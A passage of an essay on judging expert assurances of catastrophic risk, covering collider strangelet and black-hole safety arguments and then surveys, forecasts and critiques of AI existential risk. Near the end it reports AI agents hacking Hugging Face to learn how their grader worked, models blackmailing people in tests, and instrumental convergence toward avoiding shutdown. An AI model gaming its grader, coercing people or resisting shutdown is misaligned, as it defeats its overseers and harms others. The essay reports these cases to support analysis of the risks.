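| Iron on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion |
| Gold on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The closest match to RHIC, gold on iron at RHIC's own energy, gave no useful limit. In the first version of their review, the reviewers said that the limits of 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticized them, they dropped that phrase and said they were not trying to decide what limit would be acceptable. Kent's own article for years gave the second figure as 2 in 10,000, a copying error he corrected in 2015 after Eric Johnson, a law professor, asked about it.

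Kent multiplied the limits by the world's population, then about six billion. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone gives 600,000 expected deaths, the revised limit of 1 in 100,000 gives 60,000, and even the limit of 1 in 50 million from Dar and colleagues gives 120. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula told New Scientist that multiplying the limits by the population was "absurd", but it is the ordinary way to calculate an expected loss, and anyone who buys insurance accepts something like it.

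The better reply is that 120 deaths is the most the supernova argument allows, not an estimate, and the true figure could be zero. Kent agreed, and thought it was exactly zero if current theory was right. He objected to physicists presenting the limits as sufficient by themselves when most of the reassurance came from theory.

An outsider could have found some of the mistakes with a calculator. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but their limit on the risk was 1 in 500 million per year, and a machine with that risk would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time. The Brookhaven reviewers had said that this limit was 100 million times lower than safety required. Over ten years, the limit adds up to 1 in 50 million. Multiplying that by 100 million gives 2, so a machine certain to destroy the Earth would meet the reviewers' standard.

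The Moon's survival was also weaker evidence than it looked. The reviewers set each limit at the risk for which the Moon would have received one dangerous strangelet on average. At that risk, the Moon would still have escaped 37% of the time, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size (a Bayes factor of 0.37). At ten times that risk, the Moon would have escaped about once in 22,000 times. Kent guessed that the reviewers had considered only a nearly certain disaster at RHIC, and the Moon's survival is overwhelming evidence against that.

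Physics cannot determine how low the risk should be. Kent cited British rules on nuclear waste, which called for further precautions until a risk that might kill about five people was below one in a million per year. Scaling this limit to the world's population gives about 1 in 10^15 per year, far stricter than the 1 in 6.5 million that Ord and colleagues used as an illustration. Kent accepted that an experiment's benefits might justify a looser standard, but he wanted people to set the standard before the experiment, with help from experts who had no stake in the experiment.

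These mistakes showed that people who understood quarks could be careless about risk, which is a different subject. The mistakes did not make a strangelet more likely. The laboratory was careless too, as Kent found that its website still directed readers to the unrevised report in April 2003.

### Black holes that no foreseeable collider could make

The 1999 review dismissed the risk of black holes in less than a page. It put gravity in a RHIC collision at no more than 10^-22 on a scale where a black hole forms at 1. It also measured the quantum effects of gravity on a similar scale, and called values even remotely near 1 "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future.

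Within two years, physicists had shown how this could be wrong. Some theories explain why gravity seems weak by supposing that it spreads into extra dimensions of space that we don't notice. Gravity would then be much stronger at very short distances. In 2001, Giddings and Thomas calculated in *High Energy Colliders as Black Hole Factories* that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then being built at CERN, could make many black holes if such a theory was right. In *Black Holes at the LHC*, Dimopoulos and Landsberg put the rate at about one per second.

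The reviewers' arithmetic was correct, but they had assumed that gravity behaves at tiny distances as it does at large ones. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes how advances in string theory undermined Wilczek's assumptions. But some of the relevant work was already in print. Dimopoulos and Landsberg cite papers on extra dimensions and black holes from 1998 and 1999. The reviewers either didn't know this work or didn't think it worth mentioning. Their prediction about later machines didn't survive, but their conclusion about RHIC did, because its collisions between individual particles were still too weak.

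After 2001 an outsider had good reason to give less weight to physicists' claims about what would remain impossible, but less reason to be frightened. The same theorists expected the black holes to vanish almost at once by giving off particles, a process called Hawking radiation, and looked forward to seeing it.

Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how CERN's safety argument then changed. A 2003 safety report relied on Hawking radiation, but the next year a pioneer of the theory questioned it. CERN stopped relying on it and commissioned new work. Nobody had observed Hawking radiation, and the LHC was one of the machines that might, so the experiment's safety seemed to depend on something the experiment was supposed to test.

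Most physicists still had good reasons to expect tiny black holes to decay. Theorists had derived this in several ways, and quantum mechanics has a general rule that a particle decays unless some law forbids it. By that rule a tiny black hole should last about 10^-27 seconds. But from 2004 until 2008 an outsider had only this theory and a cosmic ray argument with a known gap to rely on. That was a reason to ask for a better argument before the LHC started, while there was still time to produce one.

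### Closing the gap with dead stars

Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made the new argument in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). Giddings had helped to show in 2001 that the LHC might make black holes, and Mangano worked at CERN. They assumed Hawking radiation doesn't happen and asked what stable black holes would do.

Cosmic rays hitting the Earth produce collisions with energies above 100 teraelectronvolts (TeV). The LHC's design limit was 14 TeV. So if the LHC can make black holes, cosmic rays have been making them here for billions of years. As with strangelets, though, the natural ones would be moving at almost the speed of light, and could harm the Earth only if it stopped them. Most of the LHC's black holes would escape too, but a few might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them.

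Colliding quarks have electric charge, so the black holes they make would usually be charged too. Charged particles lose energy as they pass through matter. The Earth could stop charged black holes with masses up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun could stop much heavier ones. Since both have survived for billions of years, charged black holes are not dangerous.

A neutral black hole would interact only through gravity. It would hit about one particle as it passed through the Earth and out the other side, and even the Sun couldn't stop it. So the survival of the Earth and the Sun isn't evidence that slow, neutral, stable black holes from the LHC would be harmless. Giddings and Mangano thought such objects were nearly impossible but couldn't strictly rule them out. A black hole would have to lose its charge through one quantum process while a closely related process, Hawking radiation, failed.

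They therefore looked at stars dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. A white dwarf is the burned-out core of a star, with roughly the Sun's mass in a ball about the size of the Earth. If collisions can make stable black holes that grow quickly, cosmic rays should have produced them in white dwarfs, and the black holes should have destroyed those stars. But astronomers can see white dwarfs that are more than a billion years old.

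The last step was to show that this covers every dangerous case. How fast a black hole grows depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its unusual short-range strength to its ordinary strength. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometers (millionths of a millimeter), a black hole inside the Earth would take longer to do damage than the Sun will last. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometers, black holes would have destroyed the old white dwarfs. The two ranges overlap, so at least one argument applies at any distance. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars, so correcting most errors in their estimates should strengthen the case.

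They also checked against neutron stars, which are denser still. Even a black hole that grew too slowly to threaten the Earth would consume a neutron star within about ten million years, yet some neutron stars are billions of years old. This check assumes either that cosmic rays are not almost entirely heavy nuclei or that high-energy neutrinos behave as expected.

The argument from white dwarfs has two advantages for an outsider. We would still be here to notice if distant white dwarfs had disappeared, so their survival is free of the bias that affects evidence from our own survival. The argument also depends mostly on how gravity acts at fairly large distances, which physicists have tested well, so a mistake about Hawking radiation would not undermine it.

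Suppose an outsider gives 1 chance in 10 that gravity is strong enough for the LHC to make black holes, 1 in 1,000 that they then fail to evaporate, 1 in 10 that they still lose their charge, and 1 in 10 that the Earth captures one that grows fast enough to matter. These invented numbers multiply to one in a million. If the white dwarf argument has 1 chance in 100 of being wrong, the probability of disaster falls to 1 in 100 million. At the world population of the time, that is still about 67 expected deaths, which Kent would not accept. A physicist who can follow the calculation might justify a much lower probability, but an outsider can't do so without trusting somebody.

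### Who had checked the argument

CERN's own *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) concluded that there was no basis for concern. Five physicists from CERN's theory division, including Mangano, wrote it. Giddings was expecting a visiting position at CERN. A committee of 20 outside scientists endorsed the review, and *Black holes and the LHC* (2012) accepts the astrophysical argument in a short comment. Like the signatures on the mirror-bacteria warning, these endorsements add much evidence only if the people who gave them looked for mistakes.

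Johnson doubts that anyone could have found disinterested experts. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists go there for their research, and Johnson thinks that the other half are largely their friends and acquaintances. This worry is fair for particle physicists, but much of the 2008 argument concerns how black holes grow inside dense stars and how old those stars are. Astrophysicists, whose careers don't depend on the LHC, can check that part.

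One astrophysicist, Rainer Plaga, argued shortly before the LHC was due to start that physicists still couldn't rule out a black-hole disaster. Giddings and Mangano replied within weeks, and Johnson reports that they answered some of his arguments but not all of them. An outsider shouldn't simply count the unanswered arguments, because they didn't need answers if the reply refuted a step that Plaga's danger required. But if Plaga had described several separate routes to disaster, each route needed its own answer. A third person who understood both papers could have told an outsider which was the case, and getting that opinion would have cost very little compared with the LHC.

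### The courts as outsiders

Opponents of the colliders sued several times, asking judges, who are outsiders to physics, to decide. Walter Wagner, who had written the 1999 letter to Scientific American, sued over RHIC without success. In 2008 he and Luis Sancho, a science writer, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the LHC, but the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. CERN, an intergovernmental organization, is immune from legal process in Switzerland and France, where the machine is. Johnson (2009) found in *The Black Hole Case* that no such lawsuit had reached a ruling on whether the collider was dangerous.

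A newspaper could truthfully have reported that a judge threw out a lawsuit claiming that the LHC would destroy the world, but the report would have given readers no evidence about whether the claim was true. The court lacked jurisdiction, so it would have dismissed the case either way.

A judge who did reach the question would have struggled to answer it. In a 1946 case about a coal mine under a railway, a US appeals court said it would not gamble with human life "at whatever odds". Applied literally, that would stop any experiment with a risk above zero. Weighing costs and benefits doesn't settle the question either, because, as Ord and colleagues showed, the chance that an estimate of such a tiny risk is wrong can matter more than the estimate itself.

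Johnson therefore proposed that judges examine the people and the process behind an assurance without trying to settle the physics themselves. He suggested they consider whether the theory might be defective, whether the scientific work might contain mistakes, whether the people involved might be credulous or neglectful, and whether they might be biased or under someone's influence.

The LHC does only moderately well on these tests. The theory behind the assurance had changed twice in five years. One of the LHC's magnet units had also failed in a 2007 test because its designers overlooked what the director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built it, called a very simple balance of forces. Four engineering reviews had missed it too. This engineering error is little evidence about the calculations on white dwarfs, but it shows that several reviews by capable people can all miss something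 simple. The misjudged margins at Brookhaven are more relevant.

John Ellis, a CERN theorist who had worked on a safety report, told Physics World in 2010 that there was no scientific motivation for the reviews and that they were "a foregone conclusion". To Johnson, this seems to confirm that the research was aimed at a particular result. Ellis also said that every new speculation came back to the cosmic ray argument, so he may only have meant that he already knew the answer. Either way, if the reviewers would have announced that the LHC was safe whatever they found, their announcement is not evidence of safety, but their calculations are still useful because other people can check them.

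Johnson's tests can show that an assurance deserves less trust, but they can't show that a collider is dangerous. A judge who stopped every experiment that failed one of them would stop many safe ones. A failed test would be a better reason to order an independent review, which costs little, than to ban the experiment.

### When the conclusion stays and the reasons change

From 1999 to 2008, physicists kept saying that colliders were safe, but their reason for discounting black holes changed from the weakness of gravity to Hawking radiation, and then to the survival of dead stars hit by cosmic rays. Such changes can mean that people decided on the answer in advance, or that they are right for several reasons. It helps to check whether the later reason existed before the earlier one failed. In 1983, long before anyone worried about black holes at the LHC, Piet Hut and Martin Rees had used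 cosmic rays to argue that colliders were safe, so the basic idea wasn't invented to rescue the conclusion. However, CERN also needed the detailed argument from white dwarfs, which was new.

That argument would have failed if the calculation had left a range of distances in which the Earth was at risk and white dwarfs were not. An outsider can't know whether CERN would have delayed the LHC in that case. But Giddings had already published one result that contradicted an official assurance, which makes it easier to believe that he would have published this one too.

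It was therefore reasonable to trust the physicists in 2008 about as much as their best published argument justified, which was quite a lot. Nine years of repeating the same assurance added little, because they would probably have given it whether or not it was true. There was also reason to discount their confident tone, since they had been as confident in 1999 about what future colliders couldn't do as they were in 2008 about white dwarfs.

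The LHC has run, with long breaks, since November 2009 without catastrophe, which is strong evidence against predictions of quick and certain destruction. If the risk had been 1 in 10 per year, the probability of surviving 17 years would have been only about 17%. At one in a million per year, it would have been 99.998%, so the safe years hardly distinguish that risk from no risk. A catastrophe would also have left nobody to report it. The early years are also weaker evidence about the later ones, because CERN raised the collision energy from 8 TeV in 2012 to 13 TeV in 2015.

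A disaster might also have started without anyone noticing. In some of the cases that Giddings and Mangano considered and then ruled out, a black hole would need tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth. The old white dwarfs are much better evidence against those cases than 17 years without visible harm from the LHC. Dimopoulos and Landsberg expected evaporating black holes to produce sprays of energetic particles that the LHC's detectors could easily record. Such sprays would support Hawking radiation. If the detectors recorded none, gravity would be less likely to be strong enough to make black holes at the LHC, although a black hole that didn't evaporate wouldn't produce a spray either.

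## Artificial intelligence: a disagreement that is still open

The dispute over artificial intelligence is closer to the black-hole case than the collider dispute was, because here the specialists give the warning. AI safety is a small field, and many of its members think future AI systems could escape human control and then kill everyone or permanently take power away from people. The other scientists are the far more numerous researchers who build or study AI for other reasons, and scientists in other subjects. Trained forecasters, who had no counterpart in the black-hole case, have also estimated the probability of such a catastrophe.

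### What each group believes

The newest figures for the specialists come from February 2026, when the organizers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the range was 5% to 95%. These figures cover both outcomes, so they shouldn't be read as the probability of extinction alone. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

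People who think the danger is absurd don't go to such a summit, so selection accounts for some of the 25%. Selection can produce high numbers even without expertise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event at Harvard gave a median answer of 40% to 60% before it started.

The largest survey of AI researchers in general is more recent than the best-known one. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) questioned more than 4,000 researchers, including with the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Ananya Karanam, a team member, contrasted the answers with headlines about computer scientists fixated on a long-term threat to human existence, and wrote that the team had found "a very different story". But the question shows what worries people most, not how likely they think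 a catastrophe is. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending civilization, and is certain it will spread misinformation, might well answer "misinformation".

Only 4% of the people invited to that survey responded, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. AI Impacts runs a competing survey, so it has some interest in pointing this out, but its own response rate in 2023 was 15%. It wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports the results. One version of a question asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models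 put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

That survey is now three years old, and it had critics from the start. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he had declined to take part because he thought many questions were written from an alarmed point of view and some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. The question that produced the 5% figure did not require that assumption. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from backers of effective altruism, a charitable movement that has long worried about AI.

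AI Impacts has a good reply to the suspicion that the 5% median came from worried people being more likely to take part. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. But that last result makes the number less useful, because people who had hardly thought about the danger had the same median as everyone else. An outsider can learn from the survey that AI researchers don't dismiss the danger, but can't learn much about how large it is.

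Scientists outside AI are harder to find in the surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly questions the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Physicists and biologists had no group of their own. The idea that scientists in general are unconcerned about AI therefore seems to rest mostly on impressions.

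In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the estimates depended on how fast AI improves by 2030. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant by then, and at 10% if it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

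The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks* describes a 2022 tournament that brought together experts on various dangers and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* Selection may explain part of that gap too, since about 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

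| Group | Date | Outcome | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders in AI safety and related fields | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP's experts | May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| AI authors | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
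| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

Only the last two rows show answers to the same question. The other questions differ in what counts as a catastrophe and the date by which it would have to happen, so part of the apparent disagreement comes from the wording.

Kauk also put the 2023 question to 241 AI language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. An outsider should treat the models more like the disciples of Goldman's guru than like 241 independent forecasters, because they were trained on what people have written, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or the like.

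### Ignorance or selection

If the unconcerned researchers have never examined the warning, their calm is weak evidence against it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out how much they know about it. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded.

About 78% of the sample agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Respondents could agree with that without being very alarmed. At least a fifth must have agreed with both that statement and the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, which 43% accepted.

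Field also asked about instrumental convergence, one of the basic ideas behind the warning. It holds that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. For example, a system that has to run a factory can't do so if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Only 21% of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (Field's summary says that only 21% had heard of it, which is too low, since at least 37% knew a little about it.)

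The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those who didn't know about it.

Field suspects that skepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, the skeptics are like the physicists who never opened the astronomers' paper. If 21% is the share who have looked at the research, the earlier formula gives one researcher's lack of concern a Bayes factor of about 0.81. That would lower a 20% chance of danger only to about 17%.

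The pattern could also come from selection. Someone who finds the warning plausible reads more about it and picks up the vocabulary, while someone who finds it silly stops early. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The sample included roughly ten safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship program that funded the survey. They knew the terms and strongly disagreed that the risks are overstated, so they alone could have produced much of this weak correlation.

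In one part of the survey, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages. Three warned about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. If skeptics only lacked the arguments, those who read a warning should have become more worried. Opinions moved slightly in that direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is only mild evidence against the ignorance reading, because just 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each passage, and a five-minute excerpt is too short to teach anyone a field.

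### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer in an adversarial collaboration it ran in April and May 2023, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were concerned about AI and eleven were skeptical. The concerned participants were all experts on the subject, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, or by other effective altruists. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

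Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the other side's arguments. Moving someone from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 200, and nothing either group heard had close to that effect.

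Ignorance can't explain this disagreement, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. These skeptics had examined the claim, so their lack of concern is real evidence. But the institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so the project can't show how many randomly chosen people would be unconcerned after 80 hours of study.

The two groups didn't differ much about the next few years either. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best questions was whether a testing organization would find AI systems able to operate on their own and avoid deactivation. Learning the answer would, on average, shrink a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The groups were closer about the distant future. Their median forecasts of severe harm over the next thousand years, including large falls in population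 or well-being, were 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned.

The researchers traced much of the gap to four questions: how soon AI will far surpass people, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Machine-learning researchers are well placed to judge the first question and perhaps, along with safety researchers, the second. But the third requires knowledge of biology, weapons and infrastructure, and the fourth requires knowledge of governments. So neither AI safety researchers nor AI researchers in general are experts on the whole claim, just as neither the astronomers nor the physicists were.

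The skeptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as when people spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. They were also readier to trust an argument with several steps. These differences gave the groups different starting estimates, which evidence adjusts but doesn't replace. Some skeptics still said that a 1% risk of this kind would be high, so the two groups might agree about precautions while disagreeing about the probability.

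### Forecasts of progress and forecasts of danger

Nobody can yet check the forecasts for 2100, but some shorter-term ones can now be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 participants on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. The questions covered several kinds of risk, so the result doesn't test judgment about AI alone, but it gives an outsider no reason to prefer either group's view of the danger.

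A more worried group has forecast AI itself fairly well. Three-quarters of the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* saw more than a 10% chance of "extremely bad" outcomes from AI that can do whatever people can. Their median forecasts for tests of AI's research abilities in 2025 were mostly accurate. They underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The second mistake also matters for judging the danger, because a public that cares less about AI will probably press governments less hard for precautions.

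Other people have tended to expect too little of AI. The median LEAP expert substantially underestimated progress on coding tests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in 2026 the panel's superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's effect on society.

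An outsider should therefore trust the worried forecasters somewhat more about how fast AI will improve, but that is only one part of their claim. Suppose the schoolteacher gives a 40% chance that AI will far surpass people this century, a 10% chance that it would then have dangerous goals, and a 10% chance that it would then succeed in killing or disempowering everyone despite attempts to stop it. Multiplying these invented numbers gives a 0.4% chance of catastrophe. If the forecasters' record made her certain that AI will far surpass people this century, the chance of catastrophe would rise only to 1%.

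The parts aren't entirely separate, though. LEAP's experts considered catastrophe five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress, and explained in their comments that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt. If the schoolteacher agrees, news of faster progress should also make her more pessimistic about the last part.

LEAP has also asked for forecasts about smaller harms, which can be checked sooner. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If such an event happens, they think it is as likely to come by 2035 as later. It would show that AI systems can do serious harm, but if the cause were an error in a power grid's software, it would be little evidence that AI will turn against people.

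### One outsider's attempt in 2017

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer, tried to do what the schoolteacher does in the thought experiment. He spent most of July 2017 reading about the danger and interviewing researchers to decide how much priority it deserved.

Kaufman's *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017) sorts the people he had met or read into three camps. Most machine-learning researchers thought AI with general, human-like abilities was too far away for anyone to make progress on its safety. A second camp thought such AI might resemble current systems, so making those systems safer would help. A third, centered on Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, thought safety required a theory of intelligence and proofs based on it.

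Kaufman then identified three questions that divided them: whether future AI would look like the AI of 2017, whether theory could advance without constant testing on real systems, and whether anyone could trust a system without proof. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, told him that the theorists' deductions might be consistent with one another, but nobody was testing them against the world. Littman thought the work probably wasn't progress if nobody could tell whether it was.

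In his conclusion, *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017), Kaufman was unsure whether the danger should have high priority. Highly qualified people had told him things that other highly qualified people found absurd. Some thought AI was overwhelmingly likely to go badly, and others thought it was overwhelmingly likely to go well. He believed better answers were possible, but that finding them would take much deeper knowledge of machine learning than he had.

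He used a good method, asking people who had thought about the claim which steps they rejected. But those steps were technical questions that an outsider can't judge and that no third party had settled. He still thought it was useful to have some people work on safety, and he favored slow, steady growth of the field. He observed that many of the proposed measures depended only on the danger being likely enough to be worth preventing.

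Later developments have clarified the first of his three questions most. The leading AI systems of 2026 are still neural networks, which makes it more plausible that safety researchers could learn something from existing systems. It is still unclear whether what they learn will apply to much more capable ones.

### Whether the field is reliable

Some critics think AI safety has gone wrong as a field and that its members' agreement therefore means little. One commenter on an internet forum where many safety researchers write complained that the field has long disputed basic matters, and that few of its theories have led to predictions that differ from what everyone else expects. The commenter also noted that the forum had far more arguments that controlling AI would be hard than that it would be easy. Someone replied that it is also easier to find arguments that the Earth is round than that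 it is flat. That reply is fair, since a one-sided set of arguments may reflect the truth, but it doesn't answer the complaint about predictions.

The founders of Mechanize, an AI company, develop that complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), which criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will produce AI systems with alien preferences, and that a powerful enough one would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They list cases that they think fit this theory, such as models that, in tests, blackmailed people or chose to let someone die, and a chatbot that praised Hitler. Mechanize's founders answer that these behaviors are rare, and that they are human rather than alien.

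Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model's friendliness shows little about what it wants, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Mechanize's founders also object to this reasoning, which they compare to suspecting a colleague who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares are partly right here. If a model would have learned a friendly manner whether or not it was dangerous, that manner has a Bayes factor of 1, like Ben's forecast of a dry day every morning. The cookie comparison is also weak, because people know from experience that hardly any colleagues are poisoners, but nobody has met a superintelligent AI. Still, good behavior in situations that the training didn't cover should be some evidence of safety. Mechanize's founders point out that millions of people use AI in such situations every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting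 to kill anyone.

An incident from July 2026 illustrates the charge of unfalsifiability. AI agents inside OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the program grading their test worked. A thousand agents coordinated the attack on an improvised message board, according to a summary of an essay by the safety researcher Victoria Krakovna. Instrumental convergence predicts behavior like this, because information about the grader is useful for getting a high score. But people who doubt that AI will kill everyone also expect cheating. Mechanize's founders list reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, among the plausible risks.

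Suppose an incident of this kind was 95% likely by now if the warning is right and 80% likely if it is wrong. The incident then has a Bayes factor of about 1.2 in favour of the warning, and having no such incidents would have had a factor of 0.25 (5% divided by 20%). Anyone who counts the incident as support for the warning therefore has to accept that years without one would have been stronger evidence against it. Safety researchers could answer much of the charge by publishing such figures in advance.

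Mechanize's founders have an interest in the answer, since their critics say the company's work will destroy the world. But an outsider can check their central complaint without trusting them, by looking for dated predictions that would have failed if the theory were wrong.

Other critics think the field is too closed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers who share offices, friends and funders, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. They often publish on their own forums because even a fast conference takes about three months to review a paper. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked such researchers why they avoided the usual venues. The reasons they gave included that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy,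 has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, and the article is more credible because it criticizes a community its publisher depends on.

Insularity reduces the number of independent opinions behind the warning, though it doesn't make the warning false. Many of today's researchers say that Yudkowsky's writing led them into the field. If they accepted his argument and then looked for support, a thousand of them might count as only a handful of independent opinions. One group of academics has compared research on "scheming" by AI to the ape-language studies of 50 years ago, in which researchers read too much into what the animals did. These academics want stricter experiments because they take the danger seriously.

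Yudkowsky and Soares think the lack of agreement is itself a bad sign. In "But experts don't all agree about the risks!", a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that experts in a mature field don't disagree this much about how a machine works. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, for the research behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio warn of the danger, and LeCun dismisses their warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares say such confusion would be reassuring in most fields, because physicists who still argued about the nature of matter couldn't have built a nuclear bomb. But AI companies can grow more and more capable systems without understanding how they work.

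This is a good argument against being sure that AI is safe, but it also counts against being sure of the opposite. If the field is as immature as alchemy, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, then its specialists aren't in a position to know that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They recommend that readers judge the arguments for themselves, which outsiders can't do.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, suggests that people disagree because the evidence consists of simplified models and rough analogies, and they differ in how much of such reasoning they need to be convinced. This explanation requires neither ignorance nor selection. Early in the 20th century, Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about whether people could warm the climate, because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. An outsider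 in 1910 could have checked both men's credentials, motives and knowledge of each other's work without learning who was right.

Nielsen, a physicist who is deeply worried himself, doesn't think self-interest explains much. Many people in AI safety have given up the chance to make more money elsewhere, and skeptics have more reason to stay alive than to get rich. He says much of the writing about the danger is overconfident or confuses a good story with a fact, and that many skeptics he has met have never tried to understand the best version of the argument they dismiss.

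He also thinks that the debate focuses too much on AI systems that turn against people. AI that did exactly what its users wanted could help a small group design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. A researcher who says that AI will never have goals of its own may be right, but this danger would remain. The schoolteacher should therefore ask unconcerned researchers which danger they are unconcerned about.

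### Where the black hole stops being a good comparison

People would have to build a dangerous AI, whereas the black hole would come whatever the schoolteacher's neighbors did. A forecast about AI is therefore partly a forecast of human decisions, and a warning can help prevent what it predicts. Of the six concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration who lowered their estimates, three said that policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the danger. An outsider would be wrong to take the lower estimates as a sign that precautions were unnecessary.

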